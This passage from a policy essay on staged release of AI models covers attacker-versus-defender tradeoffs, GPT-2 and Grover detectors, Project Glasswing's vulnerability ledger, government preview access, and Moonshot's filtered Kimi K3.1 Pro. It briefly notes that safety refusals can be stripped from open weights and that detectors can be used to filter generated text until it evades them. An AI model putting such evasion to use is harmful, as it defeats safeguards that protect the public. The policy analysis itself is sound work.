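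Laboratories can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, which Toner supports within limits, or forecasters can do so by identifying a coming capability sooner. The advantage of forecasting is that nobody has to wait for a useful model. If open-weight models are six months behind, a reliable warning six months before the closed model appears would double the time available.

Recent forecasts have not been very accurate. Fortune (2026) reported in July that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable until early 2027. Moonshot AI had just announced Kimi K3, with benchmark scores close to Fable's. Anyone who had planned around the analysts' expectation would have had about half a year less than they thought.

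Toner admits that very fast progress could make the buffers too short, and that some adaptations may be too hard to finish. The argument covers only deliberate misuse, and Toner is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

The decision to delay also depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a release. To judge this, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to apply it. They also ask whether a good defence exists, how many people will work on it and how easily it can spread.

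A programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software within weeks, and automatic updates carry the fix to millions of machines. But many harmful uses of AI exploit people's habits rather than code. In one case that Shevlane and Dafoe cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. A software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and society would lose something useful if they stopped.

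They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They looked only at security, so a release that worsens misuse could still be worthwhile for its other benefits.

Their analysis also helps explain whom a partial release holds back. The people who gain most from a publication can use it but couldn't have produced it themselves. A new idea mostly helps capable researchers who had nearly reached it, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training. By publishing the GPT-2 paper without the largest weights, OpenAI helped groups like the one at Brown much more than it helped everyone else.

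### The case for openness

By contrast, Grover's developers used their model to argue that defenders need access to strong generators. They had designed it to write fake news so that they could study the threat, and they reported that it could detect its own output and that of related models 92% of the time. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, made a similar argument when the company released its own language model.

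OpenAI's results weaken the argument in the case of text detection. The company built a detector from RoBERTa, a model that doesn't generate text, and found it more accurate than one built from a GPT-2 model of the same size. Training the detector required samples of GPT-2's output, preferably from the largest version. But OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes in May, six months before it released the largest model's weights. Defenders could start work with those samples before the largest model, which attackers would have wanted, was available.

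Publishing a defence can help people evade it. When Grover's developers filtered its articles through their detector and kept only those that passed, the remaining articles were harder to detect. OpenAI acknowledged that people could use its own detector in the same way.

A stronger argument for openness is that it benefits research. Within months, people were using the smaller GPT-2 models to complete code, correct grammar and write poetry. Prefix-tuning and the other later work built on GPT-2 was still possible after the nine-month delay, so the delay postponed most of that benefit rather than preventing it. The withholding even led to one contribution, the training dataset that the Brown students had to make for themselves. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times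 a month.

### Publicity and power

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how good it is. Anthropic faced this criticism in 2026 when it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to selected partners. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

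AISI recorded a large jump in hacking skill for Mythos Preview, which counts against part of that criticism, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made a large jump. Publicity may still have played a role, since a company can have a sound reason for a limited release and also enjoy the attention. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic had not published enough details for others to check is harder to dismiss.

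Limited access also gives an advantage to whoever gets in first. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation among its initial partners. There is a good case for starting with them, because a fix to a widely used operating system protects far more people than the company that made it. But small software firms had to wait, and Anthropic alone decided which organisations were important enough to get early access.

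*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to choose the early testers in a staged release. Testers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it, and a board would remove that worry. The board would also choose a wider range of testers, who would be more likely to notice uses the developer hadn't thought of.

Governments can gain power from staged release too. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare argued that the administration had in practice created a licensing system. OpenAI, for example, had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

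Looking back in 2024 on the GPT-2 release, which he worked on at OpenAI, Jack Clark cautioned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He wrote that "policy is a ratchet", since governments rarely give back powers once they have them (quoted in Willison, 2024). Controls can also become extensive. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

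A 30-day preview is very different from that, and its direct effect on the public is a wait of at most a month. The greater risk is that officials start to decide which models are released at all. China has also moved towards formal controls. In October it proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

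Thirty days is enough time to test a model. British and American government testers published their first results on Kimi K3 within a week of Moonshot launching it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Thirty days is also about as long as researchers usually give a software company to fix a single flaw before making it public. But the framework gives early access to the government, while private companies and volunteers maintain most of the software that needs fixing.

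### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, models that can hack should be a favourable case for defenders, because people can fix the software that the models attack. Anthropic tested that idea on a large scale with Project Glasswing, which started on 7 April 2026 and let companies look for flaws in important software before attackers had models of similar ability.

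By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress then depended on how quickly people could verify, report and fix them.

The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger five months into the programme. Its percentages imply a total of about 26,000 findings of all kinds.

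| Status after five months | Findings | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |
| Reported to the maintainer, no confirmed fix | 2,096 | 8% |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 0.9% |

Only 9.8% of the findings had reached the people who maintain the software. At the pace so far, about 500 a month, reporting the rest would take almost four more years. This estimate is crude because the process should speed up with practice and maintainers may already have fixed some flaws that the ledger doesn't count. Many findings may also not matter. The ledger lists more findings as withdrawn than as fixed, which could mean a fair number were never real problems.

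Open-weight models caught up in far less than four years. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, seven months after Glasswing began, and the model matched Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, in AISI's tests. If Kimi is also about as good at finding new flaws, anyone could download a model capable of finding the flaws Glasswing had found while most of them were probably still unfixed.

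The seven months were still useful. Partners could start with the worst flaws in the most widely used programs, and 202 fixes in the right places could protect many people. The ledger's totals don't show whether they did. It is also unclear whether attackers would find the same flaws as the defenders. If a large program has thousands of serious flaws and two models tend to find different ones, fixing a few hundred would do little to stop an attack.

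More people to check and repair code would have helped more than a longer delay, at least at first. Over 90% of findings had not yet reached a maintainer, and at the rate of the first five months, another month of restricted access would have produced about 40 more fixes. Doubling the number of people who verify and report flaws could have helped as much as several extra months, without keeping the model from anyone.

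### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI staged the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, launching it as a hosted service on 24 October 2026 and promising in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. During the 11-day stage, Moonshot could monitor users, block them or change the safeguards. It lost most of that control when it published the files.

Eleven days is long enough to discover a serious problem but too short to fix one that affects many organisations. The July release of Kimi K3 followed a similar timetable. Before the date Moonshot had promised to release the weights, NIST reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. The Decoder confirms that Moonshot then published the weights. The testers had also found K3 well behind the best American models, which completed an average of 28.5 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 17 for K3. This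 gave Moonshot a reasonable basis for going ahead.

For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot relied mainly on changing the model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model became better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to produce a hacking model. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives a score. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

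Moonshot then measured the difference on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can often choose between several targets. If success on one flaw is independent of success on another, an attacker who tries two flaws would exploit at least one 96% of the time with the released model and 99% of the time with the unfiltered version. Removing the data would make more difference against a single, well-maintained target.

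Data removal has one advantage over training a model to refuse. People can strip refusals out of downloaded weights, but a skill the model never learned has to come from new training. That training would be expensive because Moonshot built the model on a predecessor with 2.8 trillion parameters, though a well-funded group might still manage it. The filtered version also scored high, which suggests that general programming ability accounts for much of the skill anyway.

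Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's comparison with a model from June supports this. But comparing capabilities doesn't account for who can use each model. A closed model's developer can refuse requests and ban accounts, so publishing weights gives a new ability to people those safeguards had blocked, even if the weights don't extend the frontier.

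Defenders also gain from open weights. Moonshot argues, according to AsiaOne, that open models let more organisations check their own software, including older systems that get little attention. This could matter a lot to organisations that Anthropic never invited into Glasswing, though they would still need expensive hardware or a hosting company to run the model, and people to fix what it found. If every open-weight developer followed Moonshot's rule, defenders would have at least three months after a closed model's public release. That is ample time to fix one urgent flaw, but after five months Glasswing's partners had confirmed fixes for less than 1% of their findings.
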